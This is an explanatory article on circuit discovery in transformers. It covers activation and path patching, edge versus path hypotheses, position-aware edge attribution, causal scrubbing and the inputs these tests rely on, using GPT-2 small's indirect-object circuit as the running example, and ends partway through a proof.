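# What circuit discovery can and cannot explain: the inputs behind path patching and edge masking

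## Circuits, patching and the inputs they use

Circuit discovery is a family of methods for explaining how a neural network produces a particular behaviour. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out from a trained network's internals what algorithms it has learned. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence correctly, and looks for a circuit, which is a small set of internal parts and connections that accounts for it. To gather evidence, researchers run the network on one input, overwrite some of its internal values with values from a run on another input, and see whether the output changes. Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

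### The transformer as a graph

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts as an embedding of the token and its position. Each layer then adds its output to that vector, so the vector is always the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

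Two kinds of component add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions: it computes weights over the current and earlier positions (it "attends" to those with large weights) and adds a transformed mixture of what it finds there. An MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately through a layer of nonlinear units, the neurons. If x is the stream entering a layer, h₁ to h_H are the layer's heads and m is its MLP, then, leaving out some normalisation steps,

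x′ = x + h₁(x) + … + h_H(x)

x″ = x′ + m(x′)

GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, 144 in total.

Because every component only adds its output to the running total, the input to a head in layer 9 is a sum with a separate term for each earlier component. This makes it natural to draw the network as a computational graph, in which nodes compute values and edges carry them from input to output. A head in layer 0 has its own edge to a head in layer 9 because its output is still part of that head's input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) draws GPT-2 small this way and gets about 32,000 edges. Researchers can also use whole layers or single neurons as nodes, or give each head a separate node at every token position, and this choice limits what an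 explanation can include.

### Behaviours and circuits

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, define a behaviour as a set of input-output pairs on a specific dataset. The dataset is therefore part of what the researcher is explaining, and a component may do something quite different on another kind of text. A circuit is a subset of the graph that someone claims is responsible for the behaviour on that dataset. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list as one weakness of the method that humans choose these tasks, because a network's computation may not be divided the way a researcher's dataset is.

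The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. An example prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. The prompt's contrastive partner keeps the sentence but replaces the names with three unrelated ones: "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so nothing singles out one answer. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, 100 first names, and short lists of places and objects. Each name, place and object is one token long so that positions line up across sentences.

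They scored GPT-2 small by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on IOI. The two percentages may not measure the same thing, because a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank a third word above both.

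A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, looking at each step for heads that influence the ones they had already found. They identified 26 heads in seven classes that roughly implement this procedure.

| Class of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
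| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal by way of the Previous Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the last position and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
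| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over the copying when the Name Movers are missing |

The circuit contains 1.1% of the possible pairs of head and token position. When the other heads' outputs were replaced by averages and the MLPs ran as usual, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. That is a good score for so small a part of the network, but the circuit is missing some of what the full model can use for the task. A deliberate search found subsets of the 26 heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap of up to 3.09 in logit difference.

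The claim is also limited to the kinds of prompts in the dataset. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, so that both names occurred twice, the model gave the wrong name the higher probability in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. The S-Inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well. Neither the original prompts nor their three-name partners repeat both names, and the 26-head account makes no prediction about prompts that do.

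### One patch, step by step

The basic experiment is activation patching (an activation is any internal value of the network during a run). *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as two prompts and three forward passes, or runs of the network from input to output. Here, the reference input, x_r, is the prompt about Mary and John, and the counterfactual input, x_c, is the prompt about Alice, Tom and Kate. Suppose we want to know whether head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero) matters.

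1. Run the model on x_r and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
2. Run the model on x_c and save the output of head 9.9 at the last position.
3. Run the model on x_r again. When the computation reaches head 9.9, overwrite its output at the last position with the saved vector. Everything earlier is as it was in the first run; everything later works from the altered stream.
4. Compare the new logit difference with the first.

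In the notation above, with h for head 9.9, the stream at the last position after that layer's attention is no longer x′(x_r) but

x′(x_r) − h(x_r) + h(x_c).

If the logit difference falls, the head's output depends on something that differs between the two prompts, and the model uses that output for the answer. The patch doesn't test how the model handles what the prompts share, such as English, the grammar and the need for a name next. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress this point in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", one patches from "The Louvre is in". Patching from the Italian version of the sentence would instead locate where the model handles language.

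*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists four things an experimenter has to fix: the two inputs, the internal site and the metric. To explore a network, researchers try many sites, usually one at a time. Wang and colleagues used a variant in which a change to a head can reach the logits only directly, not through other heads. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. They called the first group Name Movers and the second Negative Name Movers. To test a finished circuit, the researcher instead patches everything outside it at once. If the explanation is right, the output should barely change.

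### What to put in a value's place

Ablation means overwriting a value to remove a component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces the value with zero, mean ablation replaces it with the component's average over some dataset, and resampling ablation replaces it with the value the component takes on another input from the dataset. The patch with Alice, Tom and Kate works like resampling ablation, but with a hand-picked input.

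Zero is the crudest of these replacement values. Wang and colleagues noted that it is arbitrary and that later components may rely on an earlier one's usual output as a constant offset. They got noisy results with zero and switched to means. A mean removes whatever varies across the dataset and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of dataset matters. Because every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, an average over IOI prompts would preserve the fact of repetition, which is half the solution. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over the three-name prompts, separately for each template to keep the grammatical role of each position constant.

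Replacing a component's output with its mean can give the network a value that the component never produces. If the output is always near +1 or −1, for example, its mean is near 0. Conmy and colleagues prefer values from other inputs, citing the argument that zeros and means both take the network too far from activations that can actually occur. But no choice was best in all their experiments. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, their search algorithm did poorly with values from other inputs and recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros.

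The choice of replacement input can change which components seem to matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number and the likely continuation is a second number. The model continued with a number 88.1% of the time. Computing head 5.6 from an input with random noise added cut this to 82.5%, while computing it from a prompt with a different number left it at 88.0%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspect that the head helps recognize that a number is present. If so, both results are correct, because the noise can disrupt that information while the other prompt changes only which number is present.

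### Noising and denoising

A patch can go in either direction. Noising runs the model on x_r and inserts values from x_c to see which replacements break the behaviour. Denoising runs the model on x_c and inserts values from x_r to see which replacements restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a small example to show why the two are not symmetric.

Suppose component C produces the right answer only if A and B both deliver the right signal. Noising either one alone breaks the behaviour, so noising reveals both. Denoising either one alone does nothing, because the other still has the wrong value. If C instead needs only one of the two signals, denoising either one restores the answer, while noising either one changes nothing, because the other signal is sufficient. A researcher who only noises single components can therefore miss every redundant part of a mechanism. The IOI circuit has this kind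 of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by just 5%, because backup heads compensated.

Denoising can also miss necessary components. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a toy model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head, which copies "Nobel" to the next position, and one later neuron, which responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, since its saved value already reflects everything upstream of it, so the test doesn't reveal the head, which is just as necessary. To confirm that a circuit is complete, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend noising everything outside it, on a set of prompts wide enough to vary everything the explanation mentions. Path patching and edge masking, the two main ways of testing connections as well as components, usually work this way, using x_r for the parts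 that the explanation names and x_c for the others.

### States that no input produces

Swapping in values from real inputs keeps each value realistic, but not necessarily their combination. In a patched IOI run, one head's output may mark "John" as repeated while a neighbouring head's output comes from a sentence in which no name is repeated. Later components receive the sum of the two, and there may be no sentence that produces that sum. The problem grows with the number of replacements, and a test of the 26-head circuit replaces nearly 99% of head-position pairs. Finer tests split the network further by copying shared nodes until every path has its own copy of the input (treeification).

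Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use geometry to show how patching can produce activations that don't occur naturally. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives the patched point (r, r), which is √2·r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They prove that, for any shape except a box aligned with the axes, some pair of natural points will give a patched point outside the shape. The box is the exception because its coordinates vary independently of one another.

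An intervention that leaves the natural range is harmless if the later weights cancel the unnatural part, because the output is then the same as without that part. The harmful case is when the intervention activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In their toy network, three units add to the score for class A, and the third is inactive on every natural example. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B example flips the decision to A, as expected. But in one of the two cases, the first two units stay at zero and the flip comes entirely from the third, which the network never uses on natural inputs.

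How often this happens in real models is only partly known. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters and built a detector for successes that depend on them. They then applied the detector to the unmodified models, using patches that replaced the whole residual stream at one layer and position. On IOI and two other grammatical tasks, they found no successful patch that depended mainly on neurons outside their natural range. This is reassuring about simple patches, but less so about circuit tests, which replace far more of the network at once. The detector also misses most of the wrong-mechanism successes to which circuit tests are most exposed, those in which every neuron stays within its range but the combination is unnatural. With planted pathways, it caught at most 2.6% of these, compared with 80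 to 94% of those in which single neurons left their range.

An explanation can therefore pass because the mixed state happens to trigger another mechanism that gives the same answer. It can also fail because the mixed state disturbs a mechanism that the explanation describes correctly for ordinary text. Because patching can put the network in states that no single input would produce, it is unclear what either result establishes about how the network handles the inputs it actually receives.

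## What nodes, edges and paths can state

Before testing an explanation, a researcher has to specify which parts of the network get values from the reference input x_r and which from the counterfactual input x_c. The specification can be a list of nodes, edges or paths, in increasing order of detail. The extra detail matters when one component has two functions, because a less detailed list then groups connections that the researcher wants to keep separate.

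### One input for each path

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduce path patching with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running total. If the total after the first layer is A(x) = f₀(x) + x, the network computes

G(x) = f₁(A(x)) + A(x).

Suppose a researcher thinks that both layers matter but that f₁ doesn't use f₀'s output. This can happen in a transformer when an attention layer reads from different directions of the residual stream than an earlier layer writes to. Patching f₀ would not test the idea, because f₀'s output also goes straight to the end of the network, where the researcher expects it to matter. The researcher needs to change what f₁ receives from f₀ without changing what f₀ sends directly to the end.

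Treeification makes this possible. Wherever several later nodes use the same value, each gets its own copy of that value and of everything upstream of it. Here both f₁ and the output use A, so A splits in two, and each copy of A reads x once directly and once through f₀. In algebra, this means writing out A wherever it occurs,

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x,

and then giving each x its own label:

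G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

Each label now belongs to exactly one path.

| Input | Path |
|---|---|
| x₀ | Straight to the output |
| x₁ | Through f₀, then to the output |
| x₂ | Through f₁ only |
| x₃ | Through f₀, then f₁ |

With the same x in all four places, G_T gives back G(x). The idea that f₁ ignores f₀ amounts to the claim that the path of x₃ doesn't matter. To test it, the researcher computes

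G_T(x_r, x_r, x_r, x_c) = f₁(f₀(x_c) + x_r) + f₀(x_r) + x_r

and compares the result with G(x_r). This is a mixed input: f₀ runs twice, on different inputs, within a single calculation.

In the general definition, a hypothesis consists of a computational graph, a set P of paths claimed to be important, a measure δ of the difference between two outputs, and a distribution D of pairs (x_r, x_c). If the graph has N paths, p₁ to p_N, the patched network is

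G_H(x_r, x_c) = G_T(x₁, …, x_N), with xᵢ = x_r if pᵢ is in P, and xᵢ = x_c if it is not.

Strictly, the hypothesis is right only if δ(G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c)) is zero for every pair in D. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found this too demanding for modern networks, since the researcher would have to call nearly everything important or severely shrink the dataset. They average δ over D instead.

### Claims that an edge list cannot express

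A list of nodes can't express that f₁ doesn't use the output of f₀. Both layers matter, so both go on the list, and the "patched" network is the original network running on x_r. A list of edges can express it by leaving out the edge from f₀ to f₁ and keeping the other five. In this small network, edges can express everything that paths can. There are four paths and therefore 16 possible sets of paths, and for each set there is a list of edges that contains exactly those paths.

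A third layer changes this. Take three blocks in sequence, f₁, f₂ and f₃, each of which reads the sum of the input and all earlier blocks' outputs. The graph has 10 edges: four leave the input, three leave f₁, two leave f₂ and one leaves f₃. A path can go through each block or skip it, so there are 2³ = 8 paths. Now consider the claim that f₂'s reading of the input matters only to f₃, and its reading of f₁ only to the output. This could be true if f₂ writes two results in different directions, one of which only f₃ reads. The claim covers two paths:

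input → f₂ → f₃ → output

input → f₁ → f₂ → output

To keep both, an edge list needs all six edges along these routes, but the same six edges also form two paths that the claim excludes:

input → f₂ → output

input → f₁ → f₂ → f₃ → output

The two formats therefore lead to different tests. With the edge list, f₂ runs once, and both f₃ and the output receive f₂(x_r + f₁(x_r)). Under path patching, f₃ receives f₂(x_r + f₁(x_c)), while the output receives f₂(x_c + f₁(x_r)). If the claim is wrong and f₃ also depends on f₁ through f₂, path patching can reveal the mistake, but the edge test can't because f₃ still receives the effect of f₁(x_r) through f₂.

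For the three-block network, it is possible to count how many of the 2⁸ = 256 sets of paths each format can single out.

| Format | Items to choose from | Sets of paths it can single out |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 3 | 8 |
| Edges | 10 | 160 |
| Paths | 8 | 256 |

All 96 sets that edges cannot express involve f₂, the only block with more than one incoming edge and more than one outgoing edge. Nearly every component in a deep network has more than one of each.

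### Edges and paths in real models

In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path goes through one of the 12 heads or skips them all, then goes through the MLP or skips it. That gives 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer, so the graph has 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths but only 11,611 edges.

The figure of about 32,000 edges comes from a finer graph, which gives each attention head separate inputs for its query, keys and values. The query determines what the current position looks for, the keys determine how well each position matches, and the values are what the head copies. Separating these inputs brings the count to 32,491 edges and raises the number of paths to 74¹², or about 2.7 × 10²².

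The number of edges depends more on how many components a model has than on their size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists 1,324 edges for Pythia-70m, a small open model with six layers of eight heads. In Pythia models, the heads and the MLP of a layer run in parallel, so a path can go through one of the eight heads, go through the MLP, or skip the layer. That gives ten options per layer and a million paths across the six layers. Pythia-1b has more parameters than Pythia-410m but fewer layers and heads, so it has only about 10,000 edges, compared with about 81,000 for Pythia-410m.

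A search algorithm can assign a score or a mask value to each of 32,000 edges, but not to each of 10¹⁷ paths, so edges are a practical compromise. ACDC, the search algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, works mainly on edges rather than nodes. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) explains that this is because edges can capture how later heads build on what earlier heads have computed.

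Researchers who use path patching describe paths in groups. On their prompts about an organization's estimates, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the claim that, of the paths through GPT-2 small's heads, only those through heads 9.1 and 8.8 matter. Allowing these two heads recovered 72.8% of the loss, the model's prediction error, and allowing eight of the 144 heads recovered 98.0%. Their software doesn't have to build the full tree. All unimportant paths share the same x_c, so many branches contain identical calculations, which the program can do once and store.

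### What information a node carries

A list of paths specifies where information flows but not what the information is. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *InversionView* with a small transformer they trained to count letters. Its inputs are strings such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:8", where the letter after the bar is the target and the final number is how often it occurs before the bar. The model has two layers with one head each and predicts the number correctly in 99.53% of test cases. In the first layer, the target letter attends to its earlier occurrences. In the second, the colon attends to the target letter and receives the result.

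Patching confirms this route but doesn't show whether the model uses it to pass on the letter's identity, its positions or its count. To find out, Huang and colleagues trained a second model to generate other inputs that produce nearly the same activation. The activation encodes whatever those inputs have in common. Inputs generated from the activation after the first layer's MLP shared both the target letter and its count. Inputs generated from the activation at the colon shared the count but had different target letters, so the model had largely dropped the letter's identity by then.

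Causal scrubbing lets a researcher include this kind of claim in the hypothesis. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues) describes it as evaluating hypotheses about what information is present at every part of a model and how the model combines it. The researcher draws a second, simpler graph that computes the count, for example, and matches its nodes to nodes in the network. If the head at the colon carries only the count, its output on a string with eight v's should be interchangeable with its output on a string with eight m's. The test can check this by swapping one for the other.

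Each such claim sorts the inputs into classes whose members are interchangeable at a given node. Path patching allows only the two extreme cases. On an important path, each input has its own class, so no other input can replace x_r. On an unimportant path, all inputs share one class, so any input can replace it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore call path patching a simpler special case of causal scrubbing.

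### Redrawing the graph

A researcher can also gain detail by changing the graph. Any graph that gives the same output as the network on every input is a legitimate starting point, and treeification is one such rewrite. Another is to split a head's output h(x) into the part that lies in a chosen subspace and the remainder, where P is the projection onto the subspace:

h(x) = P h(x) + (I − P) h(x).

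The claim that only the subspace matters now has its own test, which uses P h(x_r) + (I − P) h(x_c). The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a similar rewrite for researchers who have a formula φ that is supposed to predict the head's output:

h(x) = φ(x) + (h(x) − φ(x)).

The claim is that the formula φ(x) contains everything important, so replacing the error term with one from another input should not change the output. If the formula is poor, the error term contains something the network uses, and replacing it will change the output. This test is especially useful for numerical quantities, which don't fall into a few natural classes.

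Path patching uses a single input x_c for all unimportant paths, partly because the same computation can be drawn as different graphs. If a researcher splits an unimportant node into two terms that add up to it, the two terms together should also be unimportant. This is guaranteed only if both terms are computed from the same input. Otherwise, the result could depend on how finely the researcher divided the graph.

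Some rewrites of a network agree with it on every input in question but don't reveal how it works. *Causal scrubbing* points out in its appendix that one can always replace a network with a lookup table of its outputs, and that if a model makes no errors, one can replace the calculation of its error with the constant zero. The test only checks whether an interpretation is faithful, so the researcher has to judge whether it is also an explanation.

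Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used finer graphs to test an account of induction, the copying that lets a model continue "I missed you so bad I missed you so" with "bad". In the minimal account, an early head records at each token which token came before it. A later induction head attends to a token whose recorded predecessor matches the current token, and copies it. In the example, the current token is the second "so", and the head copies the "bad" that follows the first. They turned this account into three claims about the induction heads of a two-layer transformer without MLPs: the query depends directly on the current token, the value depends directly on the copied token, and the key depends only on the early head. They tested the claims on 100,000 passages of web text, with a scale on which 0% is no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter.

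All three claims together scored 28.2%, so they missed most of what the induction heads do on ordinary text. Several first-layer heads partly attend to their own position, so they pass on the same token in a transformed form, and the induction heads might read that version too. To include this route for a single token, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues spliced inputs, taking that token from x_r and the rest of the text from x_c. This raised the score to 48.6%. Matching on up to three tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. They then allowed for one head's tendency to repeat certain earlier tokens whether or not the preceding text matches, which raised it to 73.5%. The better score required a longer list of paths, and about a quarter of the effect remained unexplained.

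### Stricter tests or richer hypotheses

Researchers disagree somewhat about what treeification is for. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, call it the only way causal scrubbing is stricter than the other methods they compare, which work on the original graph. In their example, A feeds B and C, B feeds C and D, and C feeds D. Because B has only one value at a time, no set of patches on this graph can make D depend on more than two different inputs. The tree separates the three paths from A to D (A–B–D, A–B–C–D and A–C–D), so each can have its own input. An explanation might therefore pass every test on the original graph but fail a test that gives the three paths different inputs.

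A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that treeification makes hypotheses more expressive rather than making the test stricter. For example, it lets a researcher state that head 0 in layer 0 matters to head 5 in layer 1 and to nothing else. A respondent accepted this for treeification but doubted that it holds for rewriting in general, because if any rewrite is allowed, a hypothesis about the new graph may no longer be a precise claim about the original computation.

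Whether treeification makes a test stricter depends on the test. Path patching uses only two inputs. If a researcher lists the paths formed by an explanation's edges and runs the test on the tree, the output is exactly the same as in the edge test, because a missing edge carries its value from x_c in both cases and everything else follows from that. Treeification therefore doesn't make path patching stricter, but it does allow claims that no edge list can express. It makes a test stricter only when copies of the same node can receive several different inputs, as in causal scrubbing.

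### When the relevant positions move

In the graphs counted above, each head is one node for the whole text, so an edge between two heads stands for that connection at every token position. The edge therefore doesn't specify which positions matter. In the letter-counting model, these depend on the target letter. In the string "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc", the relevant positions are 1, 2, 6, 9, 10, 11, 13 and 15 if the target is v, and 3, 8 and 12 if it is z.

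Huang and colleagues see two ways to draw a circuit for such a task, both unsatisfactory. A single circuit for all inputs would connect every letter to one node, which would do all the selecting and counting internally. The circuit would link the embeddings, heads and MLPs but show nothing nontrivial about the algorithm. The alternative is a separate circuit for each input, with different wiring for different strings. Path patching every input separately doesn't scale well, and someone would still have to explain how the wiring depends on the string, which is the problem input-dependent explanations try to solve.

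Many tasks are easier, because the important tokens have stable roles even if their positions shift. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, developed a method for these cases. It builds on edge attribution patching, which estimates how much patching an edge would change a metric M, such as the logit difference, without carrying out the patch. For an edge from u to v, the estimate is

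g = (z_u* − z_u) · ∇_v M,

where z_u and z_u* are u's outputs on the reference and counterfactual inputs, and ∇_v M describes how M responds to small changes in v's input. The usual practice is to add up an edge's scores over all positions. A score of 100 at one position and −100 at another then sum to zero, and an important edge looks irrelevant. Summing also favours edges with small effects in many places over edges with a large effect in one.

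Both problems occur on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. Haklay and colleagues compared this with ranking edges in the same way on different subsets of the data, which changed 3.9%. The bias towards widespread weak effects changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between subsets.

Position-aware edge attribution patching gives each component a separate node at every position and adds edges between positions for the queries, keys and values inside attention heads. To score the value that a head at position t reads from position s, it recomputes the head's output with only that value replaced:

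z* = W_O · softmax(q_t Kᵀ / √d) · [v₁, …, v_s*, …, v_t].

Here, q_t is the query, K contains the keys, d is the length of a key, and W_O is the matrix that writes the result to the residual stream. The edge's score is the difference between z* and the original output, multiplied by the gradient as before. The resulting graph is much larger, averaging about 590,000 edges for GPT-2 small and 26 million for Llama-3-8B on indirect object prompts.

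Haklay and colleagues combine scores across prompts of different lengths by using a schema, which divides every prompt into the same sequence of labelled spans. The subject span is "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and might be "Black Plague" in another prompt, where its two tokens count as one position. They add up the scores of all token-level edges between two spans, average these sums over the dataset and build the circuit from the averages. To test the circuit, they convert each of its edges back into the corresponding token-level edges of each prompt.

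They tested this on identifying indirect objects, completing a date range with a later year, and sentences in which gender stereotypes lead the model to misread a pronoun. They measured how often the circuit's top prediction matched the full model's. Circuits with positions reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than circuits without them, and needed orders of magnitude fewer edges on the date task. Part of this reduction comes from the format, because a circuit without positions has to include an edge at every position even if the edge is needed at only one.

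Schemas written by a language model worked about as well as human ones when the language model was told which tokens most affected the model under study. Without this information, the language model put all four digits of the starting year in one span. The human schema and the informed schema both separated the century from the last two digits, which determine the valid continuations. The circuit from the uninformed schema was less faithful at small sizes.

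The spans must come in the same order in every prompt. Even in the indirect-object task, the indirect object is the first name in some prompts and the second in others. Haklay and colleagues treated these as two datasets with separate schemas, since a common schema would have to put both names in one span and mix their signals. In the letter-counting task, the target letters are scattered differently in each prompt. A schema would have to treat everything before the bar as a single span, and the circuit would again connect every letter to one node.

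## How many inputs a patched network is tested on

A treeified network with N paths is a function with N input slots, one for each path. In ordinary use every slot holds the same input, so a dataset of n inputs gives n runs. Path patching fills the slots with only two inputs, x_r and x_c, which gives n² pairs for each hypothesis. If each slot can hold any input, there are n^N combinations.

| Kind of input | Number | With n = 1,000 and N = 4 |
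|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | n | 10³ |
| Pairs for one path-patching hypothesis | n² | 10⁶ |
| All mixed inputs | n^N | 10¹² |

The pairs include the ordinary inputs, since x_c can equal x_r, but the other 999,000 pairs may put the network in states it never reaches without patching. A different hypothesis would put the two inputs in different slots, but all 16 possible sets of paths together cover only the mixed inputs made from at most two dataset inputs. These number about 7 million, or 0.0007% of the total.

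The number of mixed inputs grows quickly with depth. GPT-2 small has about 10¹⁷ paths, so with 1,000 texts the number of mixed inputs has nearly 3 × 10¹⁷ digits, while the number of pairs is still a million.

Most experiments test only a sample of the possible input pairs. In their test on "The organization estimates that [N]-", Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues let N range from 0 to 100, which gives 10,201 pairs, and averaged over 100 of them for each head. They point out that a small sample can miss rare inputs on which the explanation fails badly, and that the average error can be low even if the error on some inputs is very large.

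### Why path patching reuses one counterfactual

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a single x_c for all the unimportant paths. Drawing a separate x_c for each path would have covered far more of the space, but a single x_c saves computation, makes the result independent of how finely someone divides the graph, and avoids two problems with components that work together.

Suppose three components all compute the same function f, and a later node V takes the average. With a single x_c, V outputs f(x_c), exactly as it would in an ordinary run on x_c. With three counterfactual inputs, it outputs

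(f(x_c1) + f(x_c2) + f(x_c3)) / 3.

If f is +1 on half the dataset and −1 on the other half, this average is +1/3 or −1/3 three times out of four. V never produces either value on a single input, so whatever reads V may respond unusually to these values.

Components can also cancel each other's effects. Suppose f₀(x) is close to −x on the whole dataset, and the output adds f₀(x) to x. Each path has a large effect alone, but the sum is always near zero. If both paths are patched with the same counterfactual input, the sum stays near zero, because x_c + f₀(x_c) ≈ 0. If they are patched with different inputs, the sum becomes about x_c1 − x_c2, which can be large. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues want to allow a circuit to leave out both paths in such a case, with the claim limited to this dataset. The drawback is that a circuit can pass while omitting two strong effects that cancel.

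### Causal scrubbing, step by step

Causal scrubbing draws many more inputs for each run and uses the explanation to decide which ones are suitable. The researcher supplies the network's graph, a simpler graph that serves as the explanation, and a mapping between the nodes of the two. Every edge in the explanation must also exist between the matching nodes of the network's graph.

*Causal scrubbing* illustrates the procedure with a network that takes three numbers as input and whose loss depends on a true-or-false label. In the explanation, node A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, node B checks whether the second is, and node D records whether at least one check succeeded. The third number and a fourth node, C, don't matter in this explanation. One run might go as follows.

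1. Draw a reference input from the dataset, say (5, 6, 7) with the label "true".
2. Begin at the output, which depends on D. For this input D should be true, so draw any input for which D should also be true, say (8, 0, 4).
3. Treat (8, 0, 4) as the reference for everything upstream of D. Its first number is greater than 3, so for A draw another input of which that is true, say (4, 1, 9). Its second number is not, so for B draw another input of which that is also not true, say (2, 3, 5).
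4. C doesn't matter, so compute it on an input drawn at random from the whole dataset.
5. Go on to the numbers themselves. A receives 4 as its first number, and takes the other two from a random input. B receives 3 as its second number, and takes the others from another random input.
6. Compute A, B, C and D from these values, and then the loss against the original label.

The researcher repeats this for many reference inputs and compares the average loss with the network's ordinary average. In the example, the reference input passes both checks, but the scrubbed run passes only one. If D records only whether at least one check passed, the loss shouldn't change.

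The correspondence specifies only which inputs should be interchangeable at each node, so the researcher doesn't have to describe how the network encodes a value. But this also makes the test weaker. If two features coincide on every input in the dataset, they make the same inputs interchangeable, and the test can't distinguish a detector for one from a detector for the other.

Step 4 leaves open how many random inputs to use for the unimportant nodes. Suppose an important node V has two unimportant parents, R and S, and another important node Z has two more, X and Y. An experimenter could compute all four on one random input, or R and S on one and X and Y on another, or each on its own input. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* calls all three reasonable experiments for slightly different claims, and chooses the second. Using a separate input for every node would make the result depend on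 how the graph was drawn. It would also destroy correlations that the researchers think the network may need, although they aren't sure which ones matter.

The number of inputs in a run grows as an explanation becomes more specific. Chan and colleagues tested explanations of a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They scored each explanation on a scale where 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is its loss with shuffled labels. The claim that three heads pass on all the important information scored 93%. Adding a claim about what two of those heads read lowered the score to 88%, and adding one about the third head instead lowered it to 84%. With both additions, the score was 72%, and each run combined up to 51 inputs: four for each of the first two heads, 42 for the third, and one for everything else.

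The shorter explanation permits fewer swaps, so it had fewer chances to fail, and its higher score doesn't mean it was closer to the truth. *Causal scrubbing* interprets the longer explanation's lower score as a sign that the explanation is subtly wrong in several places, either because it misses routes or because it describes features imprecisely.

### The maximum-entropy theorem

We can count the inputs that an explanation allows. In a network with two branches, each with its own copy of the input, a dataset of 1,000 inputs gives 10⁶ possible pairs. If the second branch doesn't matter, the explanation allows all of them. If everything about the second branch's input matters, the two copies must be the same, which leaves only the 1,000 ordinary inputs. If the branch matters only through one bit, which is 1 for half the dataset and 0 for the other half, each input in the first branch can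 be paired with the 500 inputs that share its bit, so the explanation allows 500,000 pairs.

Causal scrubbing spreads its samples as widely as it can over the allowed combinations. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* states this precisely using entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The result applies once the researcher has extended the explanation to cover the unimportant nodes.

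The lemma is that every node of the explanation receives the same joint distribution of inputs under scrubbing as it does on ordinary data, because each draw preserves the dataset's distribution. If one input is drawn from that distribution, and a second is drawn from the same distribution restricted to inputs that agree with the first on some value, then the second input, considered alone, also follows the dataset's distribution. The same reasoning applies at every node, starting from the output.

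The theorem is that, of all distributions over mixed inputs that satisfy the lemma, scrubbing produces the one with the highest entropy. The proof works from the output towards the inputs, one node at a time. Let u be the inputs to a node, v the node's output, and w the values on all the other branches at that stage. Because v is a function of u,

H(u, w) = H(v, w) + H(u | v) − I(u; w | v).

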